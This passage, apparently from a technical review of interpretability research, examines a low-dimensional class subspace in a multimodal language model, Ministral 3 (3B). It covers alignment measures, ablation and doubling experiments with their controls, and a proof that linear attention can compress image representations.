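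$$\mathrm{BDE}(S,S') = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(x^\top S y - x^\top S' y\right)^2\right] = \tfrac12\,\lVert S-S'\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are independent random vectors with standard normal coordinates. The error is half the average squared difference between the two similarities, and one can compute it from the matrices without running the model. The alignment score is 1 − BDE, which lies between 0 and 1 for matrices of the form $\Phi^\top\Phi$.

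Take one projection that keeps only the direction (1, 0) and another that keeps only (0.6, 0.8). Their matrices are

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S'=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both already have a norm of 1. The squared differences between their entries are 0.41, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.41, which add up to 1.28. The BDE is 0.64 and the alignment is 0.36, the square of the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

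If two projections keep the same number of directions and weight them equally, their alignment is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between their subspaces. These are the angles between the best-matching pairs of directions, one from each subspace. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this average to measure overlap. For two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 3,072-dimensional space, the average is about 10/3,072, or 0.003.

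Between layers 7 and 15, the texture and aircraft projections both became more aligned with the projection trained on all ten datasets. This is weaker evidence that the tasks share directions than it appears, because the ten datasets include textures and aircraft. The invented cases below show why this matters.

| First projection | Second projection | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Textures only: direction 1 | Aircraft only: direction 2 | 0 |
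| Textures only: direction 1 | Both datasets: directions 1 and 2, equally weighted | 0.71 |
| Directions 1 and 2, equally weighted | Directions 1 and 2, with weights of 1 and 0.1 in $S$ | 0.77 |

In the second row, the texture projection aligns well with the joint one although textures and aircraft are unrelated. If ten datasets each used separate, equally weighted directions, each dataset's projection would still have an alignment of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, with the joint projection, so only a higher score suggests sharing. The reported rise in alignment with depth is some evidence of sharing, because separate, equally weighted directions would give 0.32 at every layer. A direct test would compare the texture and aircraft projections with each other.

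The last row of the table shows the opposite error. The two projections use exactly the same directions, but the score falls to 0.77 because the projections weight those directions differently. Principal angles ignore the weights, so both measures are worth reporting. Another run on the same dataset from a different random start would also show how high the score can realistically go.

### Directions can change while similarities stay

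De Senneville and colleagues describe tasks sharing directions at one layer and in one kind of token. Their vision projections align fairly well between neighbouring layers but less well between layers further apart. The text projections align weakly from layer to layer before the peak layer and become more stable after it. Alignment between the vision and text projections stays low throughout.

They interpret this low alignment as a rotation, in which the model moves the class information from vision tokens to forerunner tokens and puts it in different directions. Two unrelated subspaces would also have low alignment, so the score alone can't show a rotation. The similar accuracy and effective dimension in the two kinds of token make a rotation plausible. A direct test would measure the pairwise similarities between the same pictures in each kind of token and correlate the two sets of similarities.

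Xu and colleagues ran this kind of test, known as representational similarity analysis, on Llama-3.1 70B. The prompts paired descriptions with words, such as "Earth's natural satellite" with "moon", and ended with a new description. The words came from a database of 1,854 object concepts. From the middle of the network onwards, the pattern of similarities between concepts stayed almost the same, with correlations close to 1 between layers. The directions carrying that pattern changed gradually and overlapped most in adjacent layers.

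Some of this agreement follows from the method, which selects the combinations of directions that agree best across layers. The comparison between prompts is fairer because Xu and colleagues extracted a subspace for each set of examples. As the number of examples grew from 1 to 24, both the similarity patterns and the directions agreed more closely across sets. But every set illustrated the same task, so this shows that the subspace becomes stable with more examples and doesn't test whether different tasks share it.

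This method can't compare textures with aircraft either, because correlating two similarity tables requires the same inputs in both, and a photograph of cloth has no counterpart among photographs of aircraft. The comparison would need the same pictures in prompts for different tasks, for example grouped by object in one prompt and by background in another.

### From pictures to film reviews

The most distant transfer that de Senneville and colleagues tested was from pictures to text. They learned a projection for forerunner tokens from pictures alone, then applied it to SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Each sentence replaced a picture in the prompt, with "text:" before it instead of "image:". At the peak layer, NCC accuracy on the raw forerunner tokens was close to chance, and projecting the tokens onto the image-trained subspace raised it.

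A random projection would be unlikely to do this. Under the earlier noise model, projecting onto 128 random directions out of 3,072 would cut the ratio of class signal to noise to about a fifth of its original value. The image-trained subspace therefore probably holds more of the difference between positive and negative reviews than a random subspace of the same size would. This is evidence against the subspace being purely visual.

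A binary dataset still requires little of the subspace, because the two centroids differ along a single direction and the subspace needs to contain only part of it. In the earlier example with 3,000 irrelevant coordinates, NCC was right 59% of the time. A projection that kept ten of those coordinates and only a quarter of the class signal would raise this to 83%. Accuracy on SST-2 could therefore rise a lot even if most of the information about sentiment lay outside the subspace.

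The gain could also have a simpler explanation that doesn't require shared class directions. Forerunner tokens probably have a large component in common, because the same colon follows the same word in every example. If training on pictures produced a projection that suppresses this component, the projection would help with sentences too. Subtracting the average forerunner state from the SST-2 vectors, without any projection, would show how much of the gain comes from removing the common component.

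The result makes transfer to text plausible but can't show that text tasks in general use the subspace. Datasets with many classes, such as news topics or types of question, would require several directions at once. Training a projection on text and testing it on pictures would test whether transfer also works in reverse.

### Which task it is and which inputs are alike

Two studies of language models from 2026 seem to contradict the idea of a shared subspace. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* gave Llama-3-8B 12 examples of a factual relation, such as country to capital, and tested whether it could apply the relation to a new item. The researchers estimated one subspace from 34 relations, using the directions in which hidden states varied together with the output vectors of the correct answers. At layer 30 of 32, they copied only this part of the hidden state from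 a run with intact examples into one without usable examples. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the gap to the 66.0% accuracy with intact prompts, as mentioned earlier. The count of 68 to 73 directions depends on the researchers' choice to keep 98% of the squared covariance.

They then tested whether a subspace from another task would work as well. They took the hidden state for the same entity under a different relation, copied part of it into the model as it ran, and counted how often the model's answer switched to the one for that relation.

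| Subspace used for copying | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Learned from the relations under test | 58.8% |
| Learned from an unrelated task, same number of directions | 3.3% |
| Random, same number of directions | 2.3% |
| No copying | 2.5% |

The unrelated subspace was almost useless, although a single subspace had worked for 34 relations. Both results can hold if the joint subspace is largely a collection of separate directions. It has 73 directions, or about two per relation, so each relation could have its own pair, as in the example with satellite images, textures and aircraft.

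The method may also make subspaces from different tasks look more distinct than they are. It builds them from the answers' output vectors, so a subspace learned from languages could fail on capital cities just because the answers are different words. Copying the whole hidden state had almost no effect up to layer 14 and became much more effective only after layer 21, so the experiment concerns a stage when the model is close to producing its answer. De Senneville and colleagues measured an earlier stage, before label retrieval.

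Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch on sequences from hidden sources, such as dice with different biases. Three familiar sources supplied 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of others supplied the rest. For each familiar source, they computed a task vector, which is the average hidden state after a long sequence minus the average over all sources. The three vectors add up to zero, so they lie in a plane. As a sequence from a familiar source grew longer, the hidden state moved within this plane towards that source's task vector, and its progress roughly tracked the probability a statistician would assign to that source.

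When training had included enough different sources, the hidden state for unfamiliar sources was almost at right angles to the plane. Yan and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence by itself, because a random direction in 128 dimensions has only 1.6% of its squared length in a given plane. They therefore removed directions from the model as it ran. Removing the plane erased at least 84% of the benefit of context on familiar sources but at most 13% on unfamiliar ones. Removing a different set of directions, found by optimisation, erased at least 85% of the benefit on unfamiliar sources and at most 4% on familiar ones. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, likewise found separate circuits for memorised and unseen sources in two-layer models. Yan and colleagues saw a similar separation between ordinary word tasks and unnatural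 variants of them in 12 pretrained language models, but they did not intervene in those models.

Both studies mainly concern how a model represents which task it is doing. De Senneville and colleagues ask which inputs within a task are alike. A simplified hidden state shows why the answers can differ:

$$h_i = m + \theta + s_i .$$

Here $m$ is common to all prompts, $\theta$ is the same for every input in one task, and $s_i$ depends on the particular input and averages to zero within the task. A task vector is an average over many inputs, so $s_i$ cancels and $\theta$ remains. Subtracting one class centroid from another in the same prompt cancels $\theta$ and leaves only the differences between inputs. Two tasks could therefore have task vectors at right angles and still separate their classes along the same directions.

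The image tasks may not count as different tasks in Yan and colleagues' sense. Whether the pictures show textures or aircraft, the prompt has the same format and the model has to find similar pictures and copy their label. The model could represent that rule identically for all ten datasets.

The account by Cho and colleagues is a more direct challenge, because they describe even the comparison between inputs as happening in task-specific subspaces. This may still be compatible with a common subspace, since a 3-way task needs at most two of the ten directions and different tasks could use different parts of it. De Senneville and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that the subspace is fixed but the arrangement of the inputs within it depends on the context. One could test this possibility by fitting a small subspace to each text task at the same layer and checking whether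 all of them fit inside one subspace of about ten dimensions.

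## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

High NCC accuracy in the Shared Discriminative Geometry (SDG) shows that the forerunner tokens contain class information, but not that later layers use it. De Senneville and colleagues found the SDG's directions by training on labelled tasks, which can pick out directions that no attention head uses. They therefore changed the hidden states in the running model and measured how its answers changed.

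### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe, such as NCC with a learned projection, is a simple classifier that researchers fit to hidden states to find out what information they contain. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A probe that reads only $a$ or only $b$ is always right. But if the rest of the model reads only $b$, deleting $a$ doesn't change the model's output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that probes with equal accuracy can pick out different directions, so accuracy can't identify the direction the model uses, if it uses any of them.

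A probe can miss information that a trained model uses, or find information that the model doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens on the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an informative probe in BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images, but editing the hidden states along the probe's direction had no clear effect.

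The usual remedy is to delete the information and see whether the model gets worse, a method that *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied to language models. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks the test into four conditions:

1. The hidden states contain the information.
2. The model performs worse without it.
3. The loss is larger than the loss from removing the same amount of random information.
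4. Adding the information explicitly brings performance close to the original level.

De Senneville and colleagues tested conditions 1 to 3. In place of condition 4, they strengthened the class directions in an otherwise intact model.

### Removing and doubling a component

Let the columns of $V_k$ be the $k$ directions that the learned projection for layer 16 stretches most, each of length one and at right angles to the others. These are the top $k$ right singular vectors of $\Phi_{16}$. The part of a hidden state $h$ that lies along them is $V_kV_k^\top h$. One intervention subtracts this part and the other adds a second copy of it:

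$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - V_kV_k^\top h, \qquad h_{\text{doubled}} = h + V_kV_k^\top h .$$

For a single direction $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and a hidden state $h = (2, 1, 5)$, the coordinate of $h$ along $v$ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part of $h$ along $v$ is (1.2, 1.6, 0). Removing this part gives (0.8, −0.6, 5) and changes the coordinate to 0, while doubling it gives (3.2, 2.6, 5) and changes the coordinate to 4. Both edits leave the part of $h$ at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

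The effect on a comparison between two hidden states is larger. If their coordinates along $v$ are 2 and 3, this direction contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to their dot product. Removing the direction reduces that contribution to zero, and doubling both coordinates raises it to 4 × 6 = 24. The model rescales hidden states before the next attention block, which weakens the effect of doubling somewhat.

De Senneville and colleagues applied these edits to the hidden states of all tokens after layer 16 of Ministral 3 (3B), then let the remaining ten layers run as usual. As a control, they removed 128 random directions.

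### Results with one to five examples per class

With three examples per class, the unedited model classified 82.4% of queries correctly. Removing the top 15 directions lowered accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, and doubling them raised it by 3.9. Removing 128 random directions, more than eight times as many, lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. The table gives the unedited model's accuracy and the changes in percentage points.

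| Edit after layer 16 | 1-shot | 2-shot | 3-shot | 4-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 34.4% | 77.2% | 82.4% | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| Remove the top 15 directions | −7.1 | −10.8 | −12.9 | −12.0 | −10.6 |
| Double the top 15 directions | +7.5 | +4.7 | +3.9 | +3.0 | +2.9 |
| Remove 128 random directions | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −2.5 | −2.2 |
| Remove all 128 SDG directions | −13.3 | −11.3 | −11.4 | −11.7 | −9.7 |
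| Remove SDG directions 16 to 128 | −5.7 | +1.8 | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Remove the top 15 from the forerunner token only | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −1.1 |

With two or more shots, removing 15 directions consistently lowers accuracy by 10.6 to 12.9 points, at least four times as much as the random control. At three to five shots, removing all 128 lowers accuracy slightly less than removing 15, because removing directions 16 to 128 improves it a little. De Senneville and colleagues take this as confirmation that the useful geometry is low-dimensional.

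With one shot, the unedited model's accuracy was 34.4%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among the three labels, so there was hardly any classification to disrupt. Yet removing 15 directions lowered accuracy to 27.3%, and removing all 128 lowered it to 21.1%. To score this far below chance, the edited model must often have given an answer other than the three labels, or systematically favoured wrong labels. The drop could therefore reflect a change in what the model outputs as much as a change in how well it compares pictures. Counting the answers that are not "Rud", "Baz" or "Gip" would settle this, and would also be useful at every other number of shots.

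A control that doubles random directions would also help to interpret the gains from doubling the subspace. A gain is in one respect better evidence than a loss, because careless edits are more likely to make a model worse than better. However, accuracy can rise for an unintended reason. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) edited directions associated with language in Qwen2.5-7B, hoping to improve its answers to mathematics problems in 11 languages. One edit raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the problem fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. De Senneville and colleagues do not report doubling random directions, so their gain of 3.9 points has no matching control.

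### Other routes to the answer

With the 15 directions removed, the model still classified 69.5% of 3-shot queries correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Its advantage over guessing fell by about a quarter, from 49 percentage points to 36. De Senneville and colleagues call the subspace "necessary" for in-context classification of images, but their result supports a weaker claim, that the subspace contributes to classification and the model can often classify correctly without it.

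The image tokens are probably one alternative source of class information. They carry it in directions that barely overlap with those in the text tokens, so removing the text directions everywhere leaves most of the image tokens' class information in place. Attention heads in layers 17 to 26 can still read this information and rebuild some of what the edit removed. Removing both sets of directions at once after layer 16 would test this.

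Class information may also remain in the text tokens themselves. Punglia and colleagues found that language information remained in hidden states after they removed the language subspace. A classifier trained on the unedited states often failed on the edited ones, but a new classifier trained on the edited states identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy. The same check on the SDG would mean training a new projection on the edited states. If NCC in the new projection stayed near 90%, the 15 directions would be only one of several places where a classifier could find the classes.

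The last row of the table is harder to explain. Removing the 15 directions from the forerunner token alone caused a drop of no more than 1.5 points at two or more shots, even though the model predicts the label from that token. At three shots the drop was 0.9 points, while removing 128 random directions from the same token changed nothing. De Senneville and colleagues suggest that later layers copy the information back from other text tokens. This is plausible, since attention can write information into a token at any later layer, but they did not test it. One could test it by removing the directions from the forerunner token again after every layer from 16 onwards. A drop close to 13 points would support their explanation. A small drop would mean that most of the damage comes from editing other tokens, perhaps the labels, and that the forerunner token's own class directions matter little.

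### Why random directions are a weak control

Removing random directions controls for the number of directions removed, but not for how much of the hidden state they contain. On average, 128 random directions out of 3,072 contain 128/3,072, or 4.2%, of a vector's squared length. Learned directions can contain far more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a single learned direction held 1.6% to 4.8% of the total variance, while random directions held 0.05% to 0.26% on average. If the top 15 SDG directions held 20% of the squared length, removing them would take out nearly five times as much as the random control, and the model might get worse merely because the edit was large.

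Whether language directions look special can depend heavily on which other directions they are compared with. Punglia and colleagues removed ten language directions from four models and tested a classifier trained on the original hidden states. In three of the models, its accuracy dropped to between 24% and 36%, whereas removing ten random directions left it at 100%. But removing the ten directions of highest variance, which the researchers chose without language labels, also reduced accuracy substantially in those three models.

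The bias could also run the other way for the SDG. NCC accuracy on the raw forerunner tokens was close to chance, which suggests that the class directions account for little of those states. If they account for less than 4.2% of the squared length, the random control removed more than the SDG edit did, and the comparison understates how much the class directions matter relative to random ones. De Senneville and colleagues don't report this share, although it would be quick to calculate from the hidden states and the projection.

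A control matched for variance would remove both uncertainties:

1. Over many prompts, calculate the average squared length of what removing the 15 SDG directions takes out. Do this separately for image tokens, forerunner tokens and other text tokens, because a few very long vectors could dominate a joint average.
2. Subtract the SDG directions from the hidden states and compute the principal components of what remains.
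3. Combine components of high and low variance into sets of 15 directions that remove the same average squared length as the SDG.
4. Run the classification task with at least 20 such sets, and compare the 12.9-point loss with the losses they produce.

The comparison needs several random sets because any single one may happen to contain something important. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its control used only one random subspace, which was not matched for how much of the hidden state it contained. Matching is practical, however. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compared 26 internal features associated with a model correcting itself with three random sets that were active about as often and as strongly. Switching off the chosen features reduced the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. With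 the matched sets switched off, the rate was 4.2%, which was not significantly different from the original.

The removal formula has another side effect. It deletes the average value along each direction as well as the differences between inputs, which can leave the model with hidden states unlike any it normally produces. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) avoids this by removing only the variation around the mean $\mu$:

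$$h' = h - V_kV_k^\top(h - \mu).$$

If the average along a direction is 10 and the two classes sit at 9 and 11, this formula moves both classes to 10, while plain removal moves them to 0. Both methods make the classes indistinguishable along that direction, but plain removal also erases the average, which later layers may use for something unrelated to class.

A swap would be a more specific test than removal. One could replace the query's component along the 15 directions with the component from a run with a different picture, leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. If the model uses these directions to recognise the query, its answer should change to the label that goes with the other picture, whereas general damage would produce wrong answers of all kinds. The swaps between factual relations in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* worked this way. A swap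 on pictures should cover all the tokens that carry the information, because limiting the edit to the forerunner token had little effect.

The same work compared noise of equal length inside and outside its 73-dimensional subspace. At about twice the length of the hidden state, noise inside the subspace cut accuracy to just over 20%, while noise outside it left roughly two-thirds. Equal length is fairer than an equal number of directions, but the noise inside the subspace is concentrated in 73 directions, while the noise outside is spread over 4,023. Testing noise confined to a different set of 73 directions with similar variance would separate the importance of the subspace from the effect of concentrating the noise.

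### From image tokens to text tokens

The interventions also help locate where class information enters the text. After layer 16, classification from the forerunner tokens is about as accurate as it was from the image tokens one layer earlier, and it needs about as few directions. De Senneville and colleagues infer that layer 16 copies most of the class information from the image tokens to the forerunner tokens. They tested this by blocking different parts of the path in separate runs, all with three examples per class.

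| What they blocked | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 128 text SDG directions, after layer 15 | −3.2 |
| 128 vision SDG directions, after layer 15 | −6.4 |
| Attention from text tokens to image tokens, in layer 16 | −5.2 |
| 128 text SDG directions, after layer 16 | −11.4 |

At layer 15, removing the vision directions lowers the score twice as much as removing the text directions, so the model still depends more on the image tokens. Removing the text directions lowers the score by 3.2 points at layer 15 and by 11.4 points at layer 16. Blocking attention between image and text tokens in layer 16 alone lowers it by 5.2 points. These results are consistent with information moving from the image tokens to the text tokens in layer 16.

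With its attention to the images blocked at layer 16, the model was still right about 77% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that layer 16 is the only route. Attention from the forerunner token to the query picture rises in the two layers before the peak, so some information probably crosses earlier. Later layers can also read the image tokens directly. Adding up the separate losses wouldn't show how much each route carries, because blocking one route may make the model rely more on another. Blocking the attention also removes everything else the text tokens would have read from the pictures, so lost class information may not account for all of the 5.2-point loss. It would be useful to block the same attention in each of the other layers, one at a time. A much larger loss at layer 16 than elsewhere would support the claim that the transfer is concentrated there.

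The class information that crosses seems to come largely from the three image positions where single tokens classify best at layer 15. De Senneville and colleagues call the tokens at these positions sink tokens. Unlike attention sinks in text, they appear to hold useful information about the whole input.

They then examined the three attention heads in layer 16 that attend most to the query picture. In example tasks with flowers, textures and cars, all three heads attended to two of the three sink tokens, whatever the picture showed. The heads also attended somewhat to tokens on the object, but not to the other pictures in the prompt. This suggests that the model gathers class information at a few fixed positions and that the forerunner token collects it from there.

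The evidence for this step is weaker than for the transfer as a whole, because it rests on a correlation between accuracy and attention in a few examples. The projection may also favour the sink tokens, because de Senneville and colleagues trained it on averages that these tokens may dominate. Training a separate projection for each position would remove this advantage. To test whether the model depends on the sinks, one could block attention to those three positions in layer 16 and compare the loss with the 5.2 points from blocking all image tokens. Blocking three ordinary positions would be the control.

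### Effects on other multimodal tasks

De Senneville and colleagues also edited the text directions while the model worked on seven other benchmarks, with two examples per class. They used all 128 directions this time. Three of the benchmarks ask the model to classify a new item in the way the examples show:

- Open MI uses pictures of objects with names that the examples introduce.
- VLGuard asks whether a picture and a user's instruction are harmful together.
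- VizWiz asks whether a photograph contains enough to answer a question about it.

The other four are matching tasks. In Matching MI, the model judges whether two pictures have the relationship shown in the examples. In SugarCrepe and NaturalBench, it judges whether a caption fits a picture, and in MHaluBench, it judges whether a claim about a picture is a hallucination.

| Benchmark | Type | Unedited accuracy | Removed | Doubled |
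|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open MI | Classification | 84.0% | −11.0 | +11.5 |
| VLGuard | Classification | 63.0% | −17.0 | +6.0 |
| VizWiz | Classification | 72.0% | −4.0 | +1.5 |
| Matching MI | Matching | 81.0% | +6.5 | −4.0 |
| SugarCrepe | Matching | 57.5% | +5.5 | −3.0 |
| MHaluBench | Matching | 75.0% | +3.0 | −5.5 |
| NaturalBench | Matching | 61.0% | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Removal hurt performance on all three classification tasks and improved it on three of the four matching tasks. Doubling had the opposite effect on those six tasks. De Senneville and colleagues attribute the pattern to the different roles the examples play. In classification, the query's similarity to earlier pictures points to the right label. In matching, the examples only show what the question is, and the answer depends on whether two parts of the query fit together. A photograph of a dog with a false caption may closely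 resemble an earlier photograph of a dog with a true one. A model that copies the earlier answer will wrongly answer yes, so removing the directions that measure visual similarity makes this mistake less likely.

Unlike general damage, this explanation can account for the improvements on some tasks. It also accounts for every change in the table except the loss on NaturalBench after removal, or 13 of 14. That count is weaker evidence than it seems because removal and doubling were tested on the same items, and de Senneville and colleagues don't say whether they sorted the tasks into two types before seeing the results.

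Each benchmark had about 200 items, so one item is half a point. The gain of 3.0 points on MHaluBench is a net change of six items, and the gain of 6.5 on Matching MI is thirteen. At 60% accuracy, the sampling error of a single measurement has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Comparing the same items before and after an edit is more precise, by an amount that depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If removal corrected seven answers on MHaluBench and spoiled one, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The losses of 22 items on Open MI and 34 on VLGuard are much stronger evidence of a real effect than any of the gains on matching tasks.

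On tasks with two possible answers, an edit can also change accuracy by making the model favour one answer. On VLGuard, removal lowered accuracy to 46%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Reporting accuracy separately for items whose right answer is "harmful" and "unharmful", or "yes" and "no", would reveal such a shift. If the explanation about distraction is right, the unedited model's mistakes on matching tasks should tend to repeat the answer given for the most similar earlier picture, which can be checked without any edit. Removal should also correct those mistakes more often than others.

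## How attention could do the compression

The interventions show that the model makes some use of the subspace, but they don't explain why the class information ends up in so few directions. De Senneville and colleagues propose that attention layers compress the pictures by comparing them with one another. They prove that a simplified transformer can do this, then look for attention heads in Ministral 3 (3B) that behave similarly.

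### Compression without labels

The test with random labels, used earlier to check for leaked labels, is also evidence that the model doesn't use labels to decide which differences between pictures to keep. If it did, it would keep whatever separates pictures labelled Rud from pictures labelled Baz and drop the rest. Random labels put pictures of different classes under the same name, so the model would have kept the wrong directions and become less accurate at layer 16, but accuracy there hardly changed.

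However, de Senneville and colleagues ran this test on the forerunner tokens, whereas the fall from 32 dimensions to 10 happens in the vision tokens. Every picture after the first follows at least one label, so its tokens could also attend to labels. Retraining the vision projections with random labels would rule this out. The missing test probably matters little, because the forerunner tokens seem to get most of their class information from the vision tokens, so wrong directions in the vision tokens should have lowered the forerunner tokens' accuracy too.

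### Ten pictures need at most ten dimensions

If the compression doesn't use the labels, it has to depend on the pictures. NCC scores a class by the average dot product between the query and that class's supports, so the only information it needs about the pictures is their dot products. Let $X$ be the matrix with the $M$ picture vectors as its columns. The Gram matrix, $X^\top X$, contains the dot products between all pairs of pictures. Two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix give the same NCC predictions, even if the vectors in one set have thousands of coordinates and those in the other have ten.

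For example, the vectors (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) both have a squared length of 9, and their dot product is 8. The two-dimensional vectors (3, 0) and (2.67, 1.37) have the same lengths and the same dot product, up to rounding. In general, $M$ vectors span at most $M$ dimensions, so $M$ coordinates are enough to describe them exactly. If the columns of $U$ are the $M$ principal directions of $X$, calculated without subtracting the mean, then

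$$Z = Q\,U^\top X$$

has the same Gram matrix as $X$ for any matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$. Multiplying by $U^\top$ gives each picture's coordinates along these directions, and multiplying by $Q$ only rotates the result. The ten pictures of a 3-way 3-shot prompt can therefore move from 3,072 dimensions to ten without changing any prediction.

A single matrix with ten rows can't do this for every prompt, because it would erase any differences in the other 3,062 dimensions, so the principal directions $U$ have to come from the pictures in the prompt. But $Q$ is arbitrary, so the model can always write the result into the same ten directions. Pictures of aircraft could differ from one another along directions unrelated to those that distinguish textures, and both sets could still end up in the same subspace.

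Preserving the Gram matrix keeps irrelevant similarities as well as useful ones, so this kind of compression can't improve NCC. That fits the finding that NCC with all 128 projected dimensions was no more accurate at layer 15 than at the input.

### One layer as one gradient step

The argument so far shows that a compressed version exists, but not that attention can find it. In the construction of de Senneville and colleagues, each picture has one token with two parts. The first is its original vector $x_i$, which never changes. The second is a short vector $z_i$ with $d$ coordinates, which every layer updates. Together the tokens form the matrix

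$$C = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Z \end{pmatrix}.$$

The short vectors should have the same dot products as the original ones. A quarter of the sum of the squared differences between the two Gram matrices measures the mismatch:

$$\mathcal{E}(Z) = \tfrac14 \left\lVert Z^\top Z - X^\top X \right\rVert_F^2 .$$

To find its gradient, write $G = Z^\top Z - X^\top X$. A small change $dZ$ changes $G$ by $dZ^\top Z + Z^\top dZ$. Since $G$ is symmetric, the mismatch changes by $\mathrm{tr}(G Z^\top dZ)$, so the gradient is $ZG$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is then

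$$Z \leftarrow Z + \eta\, Z\left(X^\top X - Z^\top Z\right).$$

A layer of linear attention can make exactly this update. With no softmax, the layer uses the scores directly as weights. The construction also leaves out normalization and lets every token attend to every other, including later ones. The layer computes

$$C \leftarrow C + W_{OV}\, C \left(C^\top W_{KQ}\, C\right),$$

and the right choice of weights is

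$$W_{KQ} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \eta\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}.$$

With this $W_{KQ}$, the score between pictures $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j - z_i^\top z_j$. With this $W_{OV}$, the head copies only the short vectors. Each picture's update is

$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta \sum_i \left(x_i^\top x_j - z_i^\top z_j\right) z_i ,$$

which is one column of the gradient step. If two pictures are more alike in the original vectors than in the short ones, the score is positive and the layer adds some of $z_i$ to $z_j$. If they are less alike, it subtracts some. Once the two Gram matrices match, every score is zero and the short vectors stop changing.

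### Strong directions converge first

Suppose that $Z^\top Z$ starts with the same eigenvectors as $X^\top X$. Each of its eigenvalues $\gamma$ then moves towards the matching eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $X^\top X$ independently of the others:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma\left(1 + \eta(\lambda - \gamma)\right)^2 .$$

With a step size of 0.1, the first layer takes an eigenvalue with a target of 1 from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.075² = 0.289. The table compares this eigenvalue with one that has a target of 0.1 and also starts at a quarter of its target.

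| After layer | Target 1 | Target 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.0250 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.0254 |
| 2 | 0.331 | 0.0258 |
| 3 | 0.377 | 0.0261 |
| 16 | 0.904 | 0.0314 |

After 16 layers the large eigenvalue has reached 90% of its target and the small one only 31%.

De Senneville and colleagues prove that the mismatch goes to zero under these conditions, in addition to linear attention between all tokens:

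- The short vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are pictures ($d \ge M$).
- The picture vectors are linearly independent, so the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_M$ of $X^\top X$ is above zero.
- The starting short vectors are also linearly independent. Positional embeddings, which mark each token's place in the sequence, could supply them, as could a random projection of $X$.
- The step size is small enough: $\eta < \dfrac{1}{4\left(\lambda_1 + \lVert Z_0^\top Z_0 - X^\top X\rVert_F\right)}$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$.

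After $\ell$ layers, the mismatch is then

$$\mathcal{E}(Z_\ell) = O\left(e^{-4\eta\lambda_M \ell}\right).$$

The proof has three steps. First, the limit on the step size ensures that the mismatch never rises and that the gradient $ZG$ goes to zero. Where the gradient is zero, each eigenvalue of $Z^\top Z$ is either at its target or at zero, so the second step rules out zero. An eigenvalue close to zero grows by a factor of about $(1+\eta\lambda)^2$ in each layer. If some eigenvalues stayed near zero while the rest reached their targets, the product of all the eigenvalues would grow without limit, which is impossible because the eigenvalues are bounded. The third step shows that, close to the solution, each layer multiplies the difference between the Gram matrices by about $1 - 2\eta\lambda_M$ or less, and squaring this factor gives the stated rate. De Senneville and colleagues had some help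 from AI tools with the proof and verified it in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The smallest eigenvalue sets the rate, so the mismatch can shrink very slowly. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda_M = 0.1$, it takes about 17 layers to halve. The theorem therefore guarantees little about the 15 layers in which Ministral 3 compresses its pictures.

### A simulation outside the theorem's conditions

To check the result numerically, de Senneville and colleagues compressed nine random vectors from 1,024 dimensions to 32 in 16 layers, with a step size of 0.3 and 30 random starts. The mismatch fell exponentially and ended below 0.00001, relative to the size of the original Gram matrix, in every setting they tried.

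However, this step size is too large for the theorem to apply. All the vectors have length one, so the nine eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ add up to nine and the largest is at least 1. The limit on the step size is therefore at most 0.25, even with no starting mismatch. With the mismatch expected from random vectors, the limit is about 0.09. The simulation still converges, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

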